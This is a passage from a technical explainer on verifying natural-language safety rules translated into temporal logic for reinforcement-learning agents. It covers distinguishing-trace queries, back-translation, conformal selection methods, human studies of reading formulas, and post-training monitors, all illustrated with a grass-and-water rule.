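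Both wrong formulas pass these checks because an agent that stays on plain ground satisfies both, and every part of each formula affects which traces it accepts. The checks can find a formula that forbids everything or nothing, but they cannot find one that forbids the wrong behavior.

These checks find more errors if the designer adds facts about the environment. On its own, G(grass → F ¬water) rejects some traces, such as one in which every step is both grass and water. If the designer adds that no tile is both, the formula accepts every possible trace, and a check for such formulas can flag it. Similarly, G(grass ∧ G ¬water) becomes impossible to satisfy if the designer adds that every episode starts on plain ground rather than grass.

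The designer can also run the formula on episodes of random movement and count how often the agent touches grass. If the agent never touches grass, a cost of zero is no evidence about the rule.

When several rules involve measured quantities and time limits, the designer should also check that the rules are consistent with one another. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for this and calls doing it efficiently an important open problem. It also warns that language models' translations need accurate human supervision.

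### Asking the user about short traces

A user who can't read logic can still say whether the agent may walk on grass, then plain ground, then water. The designer has to find traces like this one, which one possible formula allows and another forbids.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a procedure for finding a trace that only one of two formulas accepts. It first checks all feasible traces up to a fixed length, shortest first, and returns the first one that meets this condition. If there is none, it searches the formulas' automata for a longer one, much as Spot does. If that search also finds nothing, the formulas are equivalent. Neither formula has to be correct, because either answer from the user about the trace rules out one of them.

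| Trace | Intended rule | Next-step formula | Reversed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| grass | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| plain, water | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| grass, plain, water | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The first row comes from the problem with X at the end of an episode. A search that starts with the shortest traces would find this trace first. The designer might then correct how the formula handles the ending by writing G(grass → ¬X water), and think the whole formula was fixed. The designer therefore has to repeat the search after every correction.

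With plain ground, grass and water, there are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 traces of up to three steps. The reversed formula differs from the intended rule on 24 of them, so a few random examples would probably reveal the error. The corrected next-step formula differs on only one, the trace in the last row. Five random examples would have a 13% chance of including that trace, so a search is better than testing random examples.

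This check needs a rival formula, which a designer can build from common mistakes such as reversing the order, replacing "always" with "next", or using strong until for weak until. If every candidate shares the same mistake, no trace will distinguish them on that point, so the user will never be asked about it. The traces also contain only the names of propositions, so the user can't tell from them that "water" refers to the wrong pond. Pictures or recordings from the environment would help the user notice that error.

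### Translating the formula back into English

Another check is to have a person or a language model describe the formula in English without seeing the original sentence, then compare the description with that sentence. A description of the reversed formula would read something like "stay off the water until you have been on grass", which is clearly a different rule.

The next-step formula is harder to catch. A careful description would be "whenever you are on grass, you must not be on water at the next step". A looser one, "don't go onto water after grass", is almost the user's own sentence, so the comparison would succeed because both sentences are ambiguous. Cosler and colleagues' editable sub-translations let the user compare phrase by phrase, but the user still has to notice the difference.

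### Comparing several translations

The designer can also get rival formulas by translating the sentence several times, preferably with different models, and using Spot to group equivalent formulas. If three translations match the intended rule and two match the next-step formula, the search from the second check will produce the trace grass, plain, water for the user to judge.

Translating a rule several times and comparing the results can reveal likely errors, but agreement is weak evidence that the translation is correct. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, had GPT-5.2 translate each sentence into STL five times. The translations were wrong 77.8% of the time when they disagreed and 37.5% of the time when they agreed.

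### SCP-NL2TL: withholding doubtful translations

SCP-NL2TL (August 2026) combines the last two checks. It works with any translator and either accepts or withholds each formula.

The first part of its score comes from back-translation. GPT-5.2 turns the formula into English, and GPT-5.4 compares the result with the original sentence. It gives marks from 0 to 100 for logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. The score is

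S_back = 1 − (average mark / 100)

so a higher score means a less reliable translation. A formula with invalid syntax gets the maximum of 1.

The second part measures disagreement among five translations:

S_repeat = 1 − (size of the largest group of equivalent formulas / 5)

If three of the five agree, this score is 0.4. The final score is the average of the two parts.

#### The threshold and its guarantee

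To decide which scores are low enough to accept, the designer needs calibration examples, which are sentences with known correct formulas. The designer also chooses a risk budget α. With n examples, the system picks the highest threshold for which

(wrong translations accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 examples and a budget of 10%, the threshold can let through at most 19 wrong translations, because 20/201 is just under 10%. If no threshold meets the condition, the system withholds every translation. A budget of 1% requires at least 99 examples, even if the threshold lets through no wrong translations.

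This method, called conformal risk control, guarantees that the probability of a translation being both wrong and accepted is at most α. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new sentences, so a particular threshold may do worse.

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration examples and the new sentence are exchangeable, roughly as if they had all been drawn at random from the same source. Examples about circuits would not support a guarantee for a household robot. A translation counts as wrong if it differs from the reference formula. If the person who wrote the calibration formulas always took "after" to mean "at the next step", the system could accept that misreading and still meet its error limit.

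#### How much it withholds and what gets through

Wang and colleagues tested STL, LTL and SpaTiaL, a logic for describing the positions and movements of objects. In the table, the first figure is the share of translations that were wrong before selection. The second is the share that were wrong but still accepted, with an error limit of 10%.

| Translator | Simple sentences | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
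| GPT-5.2, into STL | 42.3% → 6.9% | 43.4% → 9.7% | 55.1% → 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2, into LTL | 64.9% → all withheld | 50.3% → 7.7% | 50.3% → 9.8% |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, into SpaTiaL | 3.7% → 3.5% | 14.9% → 9.5% | 30.9% → 8.8% |

When the researchers calibrated on all three difficulty levels together, the system withheld 65.3% of STL translations, 11.1% of SpaTiaL translations and every LTL translation.

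The 10% risk budget applies to all sentences, including those whose translations the system withholds, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher than 10%. In the STL test, the system accepted 34.7% of translations. If it had used its whole budget, about 29% of the accepted formulas (0.10 / 0.347) would have been wrong.

The results are worst for simple LTL sentences, which include the grass-and-water rule because it has only two propositions. The system withheld every translation of these sentences at budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%. At 20%, it accepted some, and 18.6% of all translations were both wrong and accepted. Since only 35.1% of all translations were right, at least a third of the accepted formulas must have been wrong.

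Wang and colleagues trace almost all the errors in this group to confused operators (52.9%) and wrong scope or nesting (41.9%). The score detects such errors poorly. Given one wrong and one correct translation, it ranked the wrong one as less reliable only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, which gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 sentences. No score based only on the sentence and its translation can be used to determine which formula the writer meant.

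#### Unfamiliar sentences

Before translation, a separate filter compares sentence embeddings and withholds sentences that look unlike the calibration examples. It is set to reject at most 5% of familiar sentences.

They then calibrated the system on one level of STL difficulty and tested it on another. Without the filter, accepted errors exceeded the 10% budget in four of the six combinations. The filter brought three of these under budget, but the worst stayed at 15.1%. Two of the three tests at the same difficulty level as the calibration also exceeded the budget, at 12.5% and 13.7%, so a designer should leave some margin.

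#### A published example of an accepted translation

Wang and colleagues print one LTL translation that the system accepted. The sentence is "if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)", and the formula is

F prop_1 → G ¬prop_2

In the back-translation, if prop_1 eventually happens, "from now on it is always the case that prop_2 does not happen". The judge gave marks of 92, 96, 100 and 95, which result in a back-translation score of 0.043.

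With grass and water in place of the placeholders, the formula is F grass → G ¬water. It bans water for the whole episode if the agent touches grass at any point, so the trace water, grass, goal violates it, even though the intended rule allows that trace. In the formula, "from now on" means from the start of the episode, but a reader could easily take it to mean from the moment the agent touches grass.

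The original sentence supports both readings and the paper gives no reference formula for this example, so the translation may be what the benchmark's writer wanted. But if a user meant the grass-and-water rule, back-translation would have passed a wrong formula with a nearly perfect score. That formula would be stricter than the intended rule, so it would reduce the agent's reward without permitting a violation.

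The marking scheme makes such errors easier to miss in LTL. The judge is told to give 100 for time constraints whenever neither sentence has any, so a rule without time limits always gets full marks on a quarter of the average. The scheme works better for errors in numbers. In one STL example, the translator attached a time interval to the wrong "always". The judge gave only 40 for time constraints, the score rose to 0.318, and the system withheld the formula.

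### ConformalNL2LTL: asking a person when uncertain

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, use a related guarantee but ask for help instead of withholding the whole formula. Their system builds a formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step:

1. It asks GPT-4o for the next piece ten times and keeps the answers that appear often enough, using a calibrated threshold.
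2. If only one answer remains, the system adds it to the formula.
3. If several remain, it puts the same question to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and keeps the answers that both models support.
4. If there is still more than one, a person chooses. The person can also stop the translation if none of the options is right.

The test used 1,000 delivery and transport tasks, including prohibitions such as "Never pick up crate 8".

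| Target success rate | Success with second model | Formulas needing a person | Success without second model | Formulas needing a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 95.33% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 97% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

These success rates cover all the sentences, so ConformalNL2LTL's guarantee is stronger than SCP-NL2TL's, which can stay within its error budget by accepting no translations. ConformalNL2LTL's higher scores don't show that it is the better translator, because the two tests used different sentences and models.

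The guarantee assumes that the person always picks the right option when it is available. For the grass-and-water rule, the choice could be between G and X, and a robot's owner may not know the difference. The system also asks for help only when the models are uncertain. If GPT-4o gives the same wrong answer ten times, only one answer remains and the system does not ask the person.

Ambiguous sentences are also a problem. In one test sentence, the robot must avoid a region until it reaches a street "while" delivering an item. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose one of two reasonable formulas as the correct translation. They warn that translation may get worse if the eventual user interprets such sentences differently from the person who supplied the calibration examples.

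### Can people check a formula by reading it?

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues tested people who had already studied or used LTL. They developed the questions in a first round with 90 students, then tested 57 students, 29 researchers and another 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
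|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People read formulas more accurately than they wrote them, which gives some support for having a person review a translation. But researchers still misread about one short formula in seven. When explaining formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 other participants mistook "strong until" for "weak until" at least once.

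The most common writing error in the study was a missing "always", as in its example of G(x → y) in place of G(x → G y). The same error in the grass-and-water rule gives G(grass → ¬water), which forbids nothing because no tile is both grass and water.

Participants did better when deciding whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Only about 11% of those 728 answers showed a misconception. Answering questions about short traces is even simpler because the user has no formula to read, though the study did not test this.

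Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave people a task closer to approving a safety rule. Their 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, saw a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL). They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

Participants each judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points), compared with about 33% for guessing among three answers. They tended to approve specifications, whether valid or not. When a specification allowed the team to lose, participants misjudged it more often than not, which is the most dangerous mistake for a safety check.

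Participants familiar with formal methods were somewhat more accurate, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Siu and colleagues also showed participants the specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Back-translation may therefore make a formula easier to read without helping people judge it more accurately.

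The task was harder than comparing one sentence with one formula, because participants had to consider every possible plan. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols, far more than the grass-and-water rule, so the result is weak evidence about short rules. Siu and colleagues suggest letting people choose between several specifications and showing example runs beside them. The questions about short traces are a similar approach.

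### Checks after training

#### An independent monitor

Once the agent is trained, the designer can score its episodes with a monitor that someone else wrote from the English sentence. For the grass-and-water rule, the monitor needs only a few lines of code to record whether the agent has touched grass and flag any later step on water. The person writing the monitor should know what the designer and user decided "after" means, but should not see the formula.

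A monitor built from the translated formula cannot show whether the translation is correct. The training cost came from the same formula, so given the same labels, the monitor and the cost will agree on every episode even if the formula is wrong. The monitor can still detect execution errors or bugs in the training code.

An independent monitor can also be wrong. If the formula and the monitor are each wrong for 20% of rules and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong for only 4%. If both reflect the same misreading of ambiguous words, both could be wrong for up to 20%. A formula and a monitor written by the same language model may share such mistakes.

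The monitor also needs its own source of labels, such as the simulator's state or a person's notes on a video. If it uses the agent's detector, it will miss any shallow water that the detector misses.

#### Reviewing suspiciously good episodes

People can review only a small share of the episodes, so they should start with those that have high reward and zero cost, where the agent is most likely to have used a gap in the rule.

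On some maps, reward is high for reasons other than a mistake in the formula. One way to allow for this is to train a second agent on a stricter rule, such as G ¬water, and compare the two agents on the same maps. Suppose a stream blocks the way on 10 maps out of 2,000. The agent trained on the reversed formula steps on grass, wades across and earns 9.5, while the second agent takes the bridge and earns 6. They earn about the same on the other maps, so the reviewers can start with the 10 episodes where the rewards differ most.

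Reviewers will also need a record of when the agent touched grass. Given the bias that Siu and colleagues found, it may help to ask reviewers to look for a violation instead of asking whether the episode is safe.

#### Searching for episodes where two readings disagree

The designer can also search the recorded episodes for behaviour that one reading allows and the other forbids. *ASQ-IT* (2023) describes a tool that lets people search for a reinforcement-learning agent's traces with formulas in finite-trace LTL. Its purpose is to explain what an agent does, but the same kind of search could test a translation. For the corrected next-step formula, the query would be

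G(grass → ¬X water) ∧ F(grass ∧ F water)

Each episode must satisfy the translated formula but break the intended rule. The designer can show the user a recording of each one and ask whether the behavior was allowed.

If 1,000 independent episodes contain no match, the designer can be 95% confident that the agent behaves this way in fewer than about 0.3% of episodes. This bound applies only to the current agent and to maps like those in the test, so the designer has to repeat the search if the task changes and training continues.
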